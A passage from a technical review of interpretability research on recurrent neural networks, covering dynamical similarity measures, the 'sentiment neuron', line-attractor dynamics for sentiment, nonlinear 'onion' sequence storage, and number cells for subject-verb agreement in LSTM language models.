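| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Change in the network's features during training | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Size of the network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that favour simpler connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

In an article with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers looking for common mechanisms to use larger networks, harder tasks or such penalties. Translation is much harder than any of the four tasks, so translation networks might converge on similar dynamics while their weights differ. But Huang and colleagues did not test LSTMs or language in these experiments, and none of their measures compares single cells.

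Their weight measure also overstates the differences. It finds the best reordering of one network's cells before comparing the recurrent weights but does not allow for flipped signs, so the distance between a network and its sign-flipped equivalent would generally be above zero.

To compare dynamics, Huang and colleagues used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It records each network's states over time, maps them into a space with more dimensions, and fits a matrix $A$ that predicts the next point from the current one. The distance between networks $x$ and $y$ is

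$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\, \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two networks have a distance of zero if one matrix becomes the other when we rotate or reflect the axes.

Allowing only rotations and reflections can give misleading results. Take a system that multiplies one quantity $p$ by 0.9 at each step and another, $q$, by 0.5. A second system does exactly the same but stores $p - q$ and $q$. For simplicity, we can apply the formula directly to the matrices that update the stored values:

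$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No rotation or reflection turns one system into the other, and the distance between them is 0.31. A third system multiplies $p$ by 0.7 instead of 0.9, so $p$ decays more than three times as fast. Its distance from the first is only 0.20, so by this measure it is closer to the first than the second system is, even though it behaves differently.

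Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) make this objection in general form in *Beyond DSA*. They regard two systems as performing the same computation if we can relabel the states of one so that its steps become the steps of the other. This means that $h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$ for every state $x$, where $f$ and $g$ are the two systems' update rules and $h$ is the relabelling. They show that two systems can meet this condition and still have a large DSA distance, and that some systems that don't meet it can have a distance of zero.

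Godara and colleagues' alternative searches only through changes of axes that come from an actual relabelling of states. It worked better than DSA on simple one-dimensional systems, but in every experiment they gave it a family of relabellings that included the right one. For two encoders with 500 cells each, nobody knows such a family in advance. They suggest that a flexible neural network could represent the possible relabellings, though it would also add a risk of finding a good fit between networks that work differently.

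## Sentiment in one cell or along a line of states

Two recurrent networks can do the same calculation with no matching cells, so one can explain a network by its cells or by how its whole state moves. Researchers have tried both for sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable. One group found a single cell whose value classifies film reviews almost as accurately as all the cells together. Another described the state as a point that favourable words push towards one end of a line and unfavourable words push towards the other.

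### A cell in a model of Amazon reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The model predicts the next byte, which in English is nearly always the next character. It has one layer of 4,096 cells, and one pass through the text took about a month on four graphics processors. They trained it only on the text, without sentiment labels.

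The network is a multiplicative LSTM. In an ordinary LSTM, the gates and the candidate receive the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ through fixed matrices. A multiplicative LSTM replaces $h_{t-1}$ in those equations with

$$m_t = (W_m x_t) \odot (U_m h_{t-1}),$$

so the current byte rescales each coordinate before it reaches the gates. As *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) explains, each possible input thereby gets its own transition from one state to the next. Radford and colleagues chose this design because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM.

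To find out what the model had learned, they ran it over labelled reviews, took the cell states at the end of each review, and squashed them with tanh. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting vectors $z_n$ by minimising

$$\sum_n \ell(y_n,\, w^\top z_n + b) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss for review $n$ with label $y_n$. The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. It worked better than the more usual squared penalty when there were few labelled reviews, as one would expect if most cells were irrelevant to sentiment. Radford and colleagues took this as a clue, inspected the contributions of the cells and found one that corresponded directly to sentiment.

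On IMDB film reviews, the cell's final values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this cell alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 cells reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues inferred that this cell holds almost all the model's information about sentiment.

Radford and colleagues also had the model write reviews while they held the cell's hidden state at +1 or −1. With the cell at +1, the samples praised hammocks and trousers. With the cell at −1, the samples mostly complained, but some contained positive sentences, and one began "Great little item." They suggest that these positive sentences may reflect the training text, which has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published random samples but did not count how often fixing the cell's value produced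 the intended sentiment.

Clamping the cell shows that it can influence the model's output, but not that it is the model's only source of information about sentiment, because a cell held at an extreme value can outweigh other cells that encode the opposite sentiment.

### What the other 4,095 cells hold

The small difference between 92.30% and 92.88% doesn't settle this either. If another cell held an exact copy of the sentiment cell's value, a classifier using both cells would do no better than one using either alone. Adding the other 4,095 cells could therefore bring the same small gain whether they held nothing about sentiment or duplicated everything the sentiment cell holds.

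The L1 penalty also tends to pick out one cell when several carry the same information. If cell A has the value $s$ and cell B has the value $0.9s$, a classifier can produce $2s$ by giving A a weight of 2 or B a weight of about 2.22. The penalty is lower for A, so B gets a weight of zero.

To see what information about sentiment the other cells hold, one has to remove the sentiment cell. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained new classifiers on the original network's cells, using all of them, the sentiment cell alone, and all except the sentiment cell. The table gives each classifier's test accuracy as a percentage.

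| Cells available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment cell only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment cell | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

On every dataset, the other cells together did better than the sentiment cell alone. The sentiment cell came closest to the full set of cells on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues used for their comparison. On the Stanford sentences, it made 39% more errors than the full set.

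Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the sentiment cell hinders classification on the Stanford data, since accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87% without it. But the test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so the difference amounts to about two sentences.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 cells, and most did better on the Stanford data than the sentiment cell alone. A set could do this without containing a good sentiment cell. If each cell gave a weak signal with independent noise, 100 cells that were each right only 55% of the time could together reach 88.5%. But they report that some other single cells rivalled the sentiment cell, so the information is both spread out and partly duplicated.

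These results refute the claim that almost all the sentiment information is in one cell, but they don't show that the network could do without that cell. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs. The cell still sent its output to all the others through the recurrent connections while the network read the review. Some of the information in the other cells may therefore have come from it.

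A stronger test would hold the sentiment cell at its mean from the first byte and then train a classifier on the remaining cells. If accuracy stayed near 92%, the other cells could collect the information without it. The same run would also show how much worse the network becomes at predicting the next byte, the task it was trained on.

Donnelly and Roegiest found another reason for caution when they added one word to the end of every test example. Adding "Wonderful" to the Stanford sentences reduced accuracy with the final cell states to 52.17%, so the classifier must have labelled nearly everything positive. When they averaged each cell over the whole sentence instead, accuracy was 89.13%. A single added word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30%. The final state thus seems to depend heavily on the most recent text, which fits Radford and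 colleagues' description of the sentiment cell as a running estimate of local sentiment.

### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues tested a more general assumption behind the interest in such cells, that units which respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured the selectivity of each unit in image classifiers as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

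where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity over the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. They then removed each unit and recorded the increase in loss.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it did. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network that classified small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Replacing selectivity with a measure of how much information each unit gives about the class led to similar results.

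This is a good reason not to assume that the sentiment cell is important just because it is easy to read. But it is only indirect evidence about that cell, because Morcos and colleagues studied image networks and did not test selectivity for features such as sentiment. Their selectivity measure also requires activity that is never negative. A cell that averages 0.5 on positive reviews and −0.5 on negative ones separates them well, but the formula would divide by zero.

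### Finding states that hardly change

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied the whole state of networks trained to label reviews as positive or negative. These networks take words as input rather than bytes, and an output layer computes the sentiment from the final state $h$ as $w^\top h + b$.

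They began by looking for the network's fixed points when it receives no input. If $F$ is the update rule, such a point satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. Solving this exactly is impractical, so they minimised the average squared change over the $N$ coordinates of the state,

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2,$$

from many starting states that the network had visited while reading real reviews. They accepted a state if $q$ was below $10^{-8}$. At that limit a typical coordinate changes by 0.0001 per step, or by less than 0.02 over 175 steps, the average length in words of a review in their Yelp data. They found about 500 such points in each network.

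Close to a fixed point, one can approximate the network by a linear system. If $\Delta h$ is the distance of the state from $h^*$, then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\, \Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t.$$

The matrix $J_{\text{rec}}$ shows how a small change in each coordinate of the old state affects each coordinate of the new one. The matrix $J_{\text{inp}}$ does the same for the input word.

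The eigenvectors of $J_{\text{rec}}$ are directions in which a step only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $n$ steps, $\lambda^n$ of the displacement is left. Its time constant is

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

the same formula as for a single cell's forget gate, but applied to a direction that may involve every cell. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 9 steps, 0.995 gives about 200, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. At 0.995, a word at the start of a 175-word review would keep 42% of its effect to the end.

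### Words that push the state along a line

In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. All the others decayed faster. The fixed points lay close to a single curve, and the slowest direction at each point ran along it. Positive words pushed the state one way along this curve, negative words the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The output weights $w$ also pointed along the curve, so the output depended on the state's position on it. Such a set of nearly stable states is called a line attractor.

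A made-up network with two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. At every step, let

$$a \leftarrow a + 0.5b, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.5b,$$

and then add the effect of the input word. Every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point, whatever the value of $a$, so these states form a line. The output reads $a$. The table follows the state after two different words, starting from zero and with no further input.

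| Steps after the word | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word adds 1 to $b$: value of $a$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Value of $b$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Second word adds 1 to $a$ and −1 to $b$: value of $a$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Value of $b$ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |

The first word has no immediate effect on the output but a permanent one later, while the second has an immediate effect that disappears. The sum $a + b$ predicts both outcomes. The update never changes this sum, which gives the final position on the line. In the general theory, the sum corresponds to the left eigenvector of the slowest direction, and the right eigenvector gives the direction of the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used both eigenvectors because a word's immediate effect can be a poor guide to its lasting effect.

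They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain tanh networks and a simpler gated design, the update gate network, on three datasets: Yelp reviews, IMDB reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Nearly all the networks had the same arrangement. One exception was the plain tanh network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

If the networks mainly add up positive and negative words, they should do little better than a bag-of-words model, which adds one fixed weight per word and ignores word order. The test accuracies, in per cent, fit this on two of the datasets:

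| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain tanh | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

On Yelp, however, the gated networks did about two points better than the bag of words, so they must have used something besides the sum.

### How well the linear model reproduced the network

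To check the approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took each state that the LSTM visited, predicted the next one with the linear system at the nearest fixed point, and compared the prediction with the true next state. The error was about 10% of the length of the state vector.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the state often moves only a little at each word. If a typical word moved the state by 15% of the state's length, predicting no movement would give an error of 15%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it's unclear how much of the movement the linear system explains.

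The linear system's errors also accumulated over many steps, so its path diverged from the LSTM's and its classifications were much worse. This approximation therefore cannot replace the trained network over a whole review, although a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM.

This study did not include an intervention on the line. An experimenter could test whether the network stores its running total there by shifting the state along the line in the middle of a review and checking whether the final output changes by the predicted amount.

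### How "not" changes the next words

Adding up the contributions of individual words along the line cannot explain why "not bad" is praise. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated networks had another mechanism for such phrases, and two of them looked for it in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020). They first shuffled the words of each Yelp review. This lowered the gated networks' accuracy by about 4%, to roughly that of the bag-of-words model, so their advantage over that model depended on word order.

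They then searched for words that change the network's response to later words. The matrix $J_{\text{inp}}$ depends on the current state, so they compared its value at a point on the line with its value just after a given word. The change was large for negators such as "not" and "never" and for intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely". The method also picked out "zero" and "five", which matter when they come before "stars".

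Such words push the state off the line, into a region where the next words have different effects. For a word $x$ that follows "not", the change in its effect on the output is

$$w^\top \big(J_{\text{inp}}(h_{\text{not}}) - J_{\text{inp}}(h^*)\big)\, x,$$

where $h_{\text{not}}$ is the state just after "not". This quantity was negative for positive words such as "amazing" and positive for negative words such as "awful". After "extremely", both kinds of word had stronger effects than usual.

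The state then returns to the line within 5 to 10 words, and the change wears off. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these displacements, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. In a simple model with invented effects and the slower time constant, suppose "good" normally counts as +1 and "not" at first subtracts 2 from that. Directly after "not", "good" counts as −1. With one word in between it counts as −0.58, with two as −0.26, and with three as almost 0.

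Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write that the effect lasts for tens of words, but their time constants suggest a shorter range. Even in the slower direction, less than a tenth of the displacement remains after ten words.

This time they intervened on the running network, removing at every step the part of the hidden state that lay in the three main modifier directions. On example sentences, the network still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded properly to "not" and "extremely". Accuracy on the whole test set fell about as much as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had almost no effect.

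The random directions are a weak control because they probably contain much less of the network's activity than directions chosen for their large displacements. Three other directions with equally large activity would have made a fairer comparison. But one ability was lost while the other remained intact, which is good evidence that the chosen directions have a specific function.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built the mechanism into a simpler model. They extended the bag of words with 400 modifier words, each of which changes the weights of the words after it by an amount that decays. Together with similar adjustments for the beginning and end of a review, the modifiers raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%. The GRU reached 95.84%, so the extended model closed 91% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. Comparing the errors of the extended model and the GRU would show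 whether they misclassify the same reviews.

They did most of this analysis on a GRU but found a very similar arrangement in an LSTM. The plain tanh network had no clear modifier directions and hardly distinguished "awesome" from "not awesome".

### Can both explanations be right?

A line of states can run along the axis of a single cell, in which case the two explanations describe the same thing. In the made-up network with coordinates $a$ and $b$, the line runs along $a$, so $a$ is a sentiment cell. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, moving along the line would change both cells equally, and neither would be a sentiment cell.

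Let $m$ be the direction of the line, scaled to length 1. Its largest squared coordinate measures where a real network falls between these cases. This value is 1 if the line runs along one cell and about 0.0002 if it runs equally through 4,096 cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not report it. They show that the cells of their LSTM look inscrutable at a glance, but this overview does not rule out a single cell that follows sentiment.

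The explanations also come from networks trained on different tasks. Giving the first sentence as much weight as the tenth should help a network label a whole review, but the sentiment of the current sentence may matter more for a language model predicting the next byte. The sentiment cell's apparent focus on recent text could therefore be a result of its training rather than evidence against the line attractor.

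An experiment could distinguish between the explanations for the Amazon network. The experimenter would first find the direction in the full state that best predicts sentiment, then split it into the sentiment cell's part and the other cells' part. In the middle of a neutral review, the experimenter would shift one part without the other, scaling the shifts so that each changes a sentiment classifier's output by the same amount. The experimenter would then measure how much each shift changes the probability of a favourable continuation, such as "great" after "The product is".

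If only the shift in the sentiment cell changed the continuation, the network would be using that cell and not the information in the others. If only the other shift changed it, the cell would be easy to interpret but unimportant for this prediction. If both did, the network would be using a distributed representation in which one cell is prominent. Repeating the test with shifts at different distances from the continuation would also show how long the network retains each part.

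Looking for fixed points would be harder in the Amazon network than in a network that reads words. Without input, the Amazon network is not doing anything like its normal task, and in normal use its state has to change at every byte to track spelling. One would probably have to look instead for directions along which the state changes slowly enough to persist across words.

### More classes, other networks and memory by magnitude

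*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extend the description of states along a line to intent detection, the task of classifying what a user wants from a request. Both cite earlier work on text classification in which the stable states for $N$ classes form a simplex with $N - 1$ dimensions: a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. $N - 1$ dimensions are enough because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

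Tracking sentiment along a line of states takes little more than addition, but "not" needs a nonlinear effect because it changes how the network responds to another word. *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory* (2025) examines this division between linear and nonlinear computation more generally, using recurrent networks that are almost linear. It reports that adding nonlinearity selectively can produce models that are simpler, more robust and easier to interpret than fully linear or fully nonlinear ones.

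Transformers also seem to represent sentiment along a direction rather than in a single cell. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the sentiment in a range of language models, and that intervening on this direction changes the models' behaviour.

Recurrent networks can also store information in forms other than directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. They first expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions in the hidden state. To test this, they ran a network on two sequences and copied the values along the supposed directions for one position from the second hidden state to the first. If they were right,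 the network would then repeat the first sequence with the second sequence's symbol at that position.

The researchers trained a rotation of the axes to find the best directions, so the test did not require each position to have its own cells. They also tried directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often the network produced the expected sequence, in per cent.

| Cells | Accuracy on the task | Directions for single positions | Directions for pairs | Storage by magnitude |
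|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The smallest networks could do the task, but neither set of directions worked in them. Csordás and colleagues then found that the update gates of a 64-cell network closed gradually and together as it read the sequence, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. They call the result an onion representation, because one has to peel off the larger layers to reach the smaller ones. In the 1,024-cell network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which stored the symbols in separate cells.

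Similarly, the single decimal number 0.352 stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 exactly, and adding 0.02 changes the second digit to 7. But no linear readout can isolate that digit. If all the digits are random, the number's correlation is 0.995 with the first digit but only 0.10 with the second, so a linear probe for the second digit would explain 1% of its variance.

Csordás and colleagues tested the idea with the same kind of change. They learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace one symbol with another, they subtracted the old symbol's vector from the new one's, multiplied the difference by the position's scale, and added the result. This worked in 83% to 95% of cases.

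The intervention also worked in the largest networks, where separate directions worked even better. A successful intervention therefore doesn't establish that a network uses only one form of storage. The evidence is stronger for the smallest networks, because both linear alternatives failed. The search method can succeed at that size, since it found separate directions in small control networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input.

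Sentiment is less likely to need such a code, since one running total is enough for most reviews. For tasks that depend on the order of several items, the result limits what one can conclude when a probe or a search for directions fails. Csordás and colleagues tested GRUs rather than LSTMs because an LSTM has two state vectors to intervene on. But an LSTM could produce a similar code by gradually closing its input gates while keeping its forget gates open.

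## Tracing subject–verb agreement from cells to wiring

A running total of good and bad words is enough to classify most reviews, but grammar often requires a network to store a property of one word and disregard the same property of a later one. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb is singular because "boy" is singular, although "cars" is closer to it. Linguists call a distracting noun like "cars" an attractor. Any number of words can separate the subject from its verb, so a model with a fixed window cannot always cover both. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested LSTMs on such sentences. The network receives the sentence up to the verb and passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet".

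In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used this task to trace how one LSTM carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. They first ablated cells, then examined the gates of the most important ones and the weights that might control those gates.

### A word-level model of Wikipedia

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network. It has two layers of 650 cells and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It was trained to predict the next word on about 80 million words of English Wikipedia, with no special training in agreement.

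Gulordava and colleagues tested whether such networks use grammar or rely only on which words tend to go together. A network could get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. They replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, producing nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". On average, their five best English LSTMs chose the right form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones. A model that counts five-word sequences scored 63.4% and 43.4%. There were only 41 original English sentences, so each accounts for 2.4 percentage points of a model's score on them.

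Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. This let them vary the distance to the verb separately from whether the attractor was singular or plural.

### Two cells out of 1,300

They set each of the 1,300 cells to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Two cells in the second layer stood out. Removing cell 988 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and removing cell 776 did so only when it was plural. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the loss was below 10%.

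| Between subject and verb | Singular subject, intact | Without 988 | Plural subject, intact | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| "probably" | 100 | – | 99.6 | – |
| "most probably" | 99.9 | – | 99.3 | – |
| "openly and deliberately" | 98.7 | 82 | 99.3 | 79.2 |
| "near Pat" | 99.3 | – | 68.9 | 39.9 |
| "near the" + noun of the same number | 99.2 | – | 99.0 | 78.3 |
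| "near the" + attractor | 87.2 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| "near the" + noun of the same number + "kindly" | 99.5 | – | 99.8 | – |
| "near the" + attractor + "kindly" | 91.2 | 54.0 | 99.2 | 63.7 |

On sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected from real text, removing cell 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing cell 988 lowered it by less than 10%. The templates were therefore needed to find cell 988, the singular cell.

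Lakretz and colleagues describe the results with an attractor as close to chance (50%). A network with that score may still have some information about the subject. If it simply copied the number of the nearest noun, it would get nearly every sentence with an attractor wrong. It could strongly favour the correct verb form with some nouns and verbs and the wrong form with others.

### How a cell keeps "boy" and ignores "cars"

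To carry the subject's number, a cell has to store it at the right moment and then preserve it. The table shows an idealised singular cell with a candidate value of −1 at "boy". The network predicts the verb just after the last word shown.

| | boy | near | the | cars | boys | near | the | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i_t$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
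| $c_t$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the subject, the forget gate clears the old value, and the input gate opens only if the subject is singular. The input gate then stays shut, so the singular "car" in the second phrase does not affect the cell.

The average gate values of cell 988 followed this pattern, and those of cell 776 mirrored it for plural subjects. However, the input gate stayed slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may help with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun determines the number.

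Both cells signal their number with a negative value. The singular cell has lower output weights to singular verb forms than to plural ones, so its negative value favours singular verbs. The weights to the two groups of verbs don't overlap, unlike those of two arbitrary cells checked for comparison.

These cells hold a value only for as long as the sentence requires it. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, ran the same network on identical passages after different beginnings and measured how long the difference in each cell took to halve. For both number cells it took about 3 words, which put them only 129th of 635 cells, so a ranking by length of memory would have missed them. This short memory is consistent with the gate values, because a number cell discards its old contents at the next subject.

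### Short distances and the other number cells

Removing any one cell hardly affected sentences such as "the boy greets", so the network must also store the subject's number elsewhere. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's state at the subject, leaving out cells 776 and 988, then tested it at each later word in sentences with an attractor. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random sentence with a plural subject above a random one with a singular subject, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is always reversed.

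The score stayed fairly high until the second "the" and then fell to about 0 at the attractor. The other cells still represented number, but it was now the number of the latest noun. Classifiers that used only cell 776 or 988 kept a high score throughout.

The researchers identified ten of these short-range cells in the second layer. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random cells. The ten cells are redundant, so none would stand out in a ranking by single-cell ablation on those sentences. Such a ranking depends on the test sentences as well as the network, since cells 776 and 988 come first when there is an attractor but not when the verb directly follows the subject.

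Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two long-range cells nearly always held the correct number, even when the network predicted the wrong verb form. Signals from the short-range cells may have outweighed theirs. This would also explain why the intact network did better when "kindly" separated the attractor from the verb, since the extra word would have given the short-range signal more time to fade.

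### Looking for the cell that controls the gates

The input gates must receive some signal that "cars" is not the subject. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for cells that track sentence structure, which they measured by the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this number rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

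Later words tend to be deeper, so a cell that only counted words could appear to track structure. To prevent this, the researchers sampled evenly from every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. A linear regression on the hidden states of all cells predicted depth with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The researchers then kept the few cells with exceptionally large weights. Removing these cells together harmed agreement across an attractor more than removing random sets of the same size. The difference was significant in four of the five tests and just missed significance in the other (p = 0.052).

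Only one of these cells, number 1150, had an easily interpretable pattern. Its value rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. So the cell marks the stretch of text over which the network has to store whether the subject is singular or plural. It does not count open phrases, although it turned up in a search for cells that track syntactic depth.

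The weights from cell 1150 fit this role. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each weight into the number cells' gates by the sending cell's maximum activity. For cell 1150, the results for the forget gates of cells 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and those for their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While cell 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut. When it turns negative after the verb, it does the opposite, and the number cells can store the number of a new subject.

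Coloured text could have shown that these three cells track number and structure. Ablation also shows that agreement depends on the number cells, and the gates and weights show how those cells keep a value and pass it to the verb.

The evidence for cell 1150 is weaker, because nobody changed its value to see whether the gates responded. The first experiment removed every cell in turn, including 1150, and only cells 776 and 988 had an exceptional effect, so other inputs must be able to control the gates well enough without it. A more direct test would clamp cell 1150 to a negative value at "cars". If it controls the gates, the number cells should then replace the number of "boy" with that of "cars". Lakretz and colleagues also don't trace how cell 1150 detects the subject.

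### Following the influence of one noun

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied the same network in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They looked for the routes by which the subject's number affects the verb, rather than starting with cells.

Let $q$ be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and let $x$ be the vector for the subject. The chain rule splits the gradient of $q$ into one term for each route $p$ through the network:

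$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{p} \; \prod_{(n \to m)\, \in\, p} \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}.$$

Each term is the product of the gradients along its route, from each gate or state $n$ to the next, $m$. If one route has gradients of 2 and 0.5, and another has 3 and −0.2, they contribute 1.0 and −0.6. These partly cancel, so the total of 0.4 is smaller in magnitude than either contribution.

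Lu and colleagues used the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys" as a neutral subject, to isolate number from the rest of the word's meaning. They averaged the gradients along the line from this midpoint to the real subject, then multiplied the average by the distance between the two points.

The same route had the largest positive effect in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer through the candidate $g$, passes through that layer's $c$ and $h$ to the candidate of the second layer, and stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb. Within this route, cells 776 and 988, two of the 650 in the second layer, consistently contributed most. This method therefore found the same pair as ablation without removing anything.

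But the other routes together carried at least 90% of the positive influence, though each may be small and Lu and colleagues call their contribution insignificant compared with the main route's. With an attractor between subject and verb, the main route, one of 6,946, carried 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. With an adverb as well, it carried 7% and 3%.

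Lu and colleagues also found that each cell matters for both singular and plural subjects, whereas Lakretz and colleagues had assigned one cell to each. The idealised singular cell shows how both results can be right. Its value is −1 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one, so setting it to zero changes nothing when the subject is plural. For a neutral subject its value might be about −0.5, so moving from a neutral to a plural subject would change it to 0, which counts as influence. Setting the cell to its mean instead of zero should show an effect for both singular and plural subjects.

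The studies also differ on short sentences. Lu and colleagues conclude that only cells 776 and 988 are important, even when the verb directly follows the subject. That conclusion is too strong, because removing the ten short-range cells reduced accuracy on such sentences.

Lu and colleagues also tested the network by fixing parts of it at their average values and letting it compute the rest. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over the four combinations of singular and plural nouns.

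| What the network still computes | "near the car" | "near the car kindly" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 96 |
| Only the subject's main route | 70 | 69 |
| Everything except the subject's main route | 51 | 55 |
| Everything except the other noun's main route | 93 | 99 |

The last row helps explain the errors. An attractor affects the verb through the same kind of route as the subject, but more weakly and in the opposite direction. Blocking the attractor's route made the network more accurate, so the attractor seems to compete with the subject's signal rather than erase it.

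The third row is less conclusive. Lu and colleagues blocked the subject's main route by fixing the candidates of both layers at the subject. This also blocked every other route through those candidates, so the fall to 51% and 55% can't be attributed to the main route alone.

### Twenty Italian networks

All these results come from one English network. The 2019 paper mentions in a footnote that the main findings held for other random starts, but gives no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) provide figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They examined Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starts.

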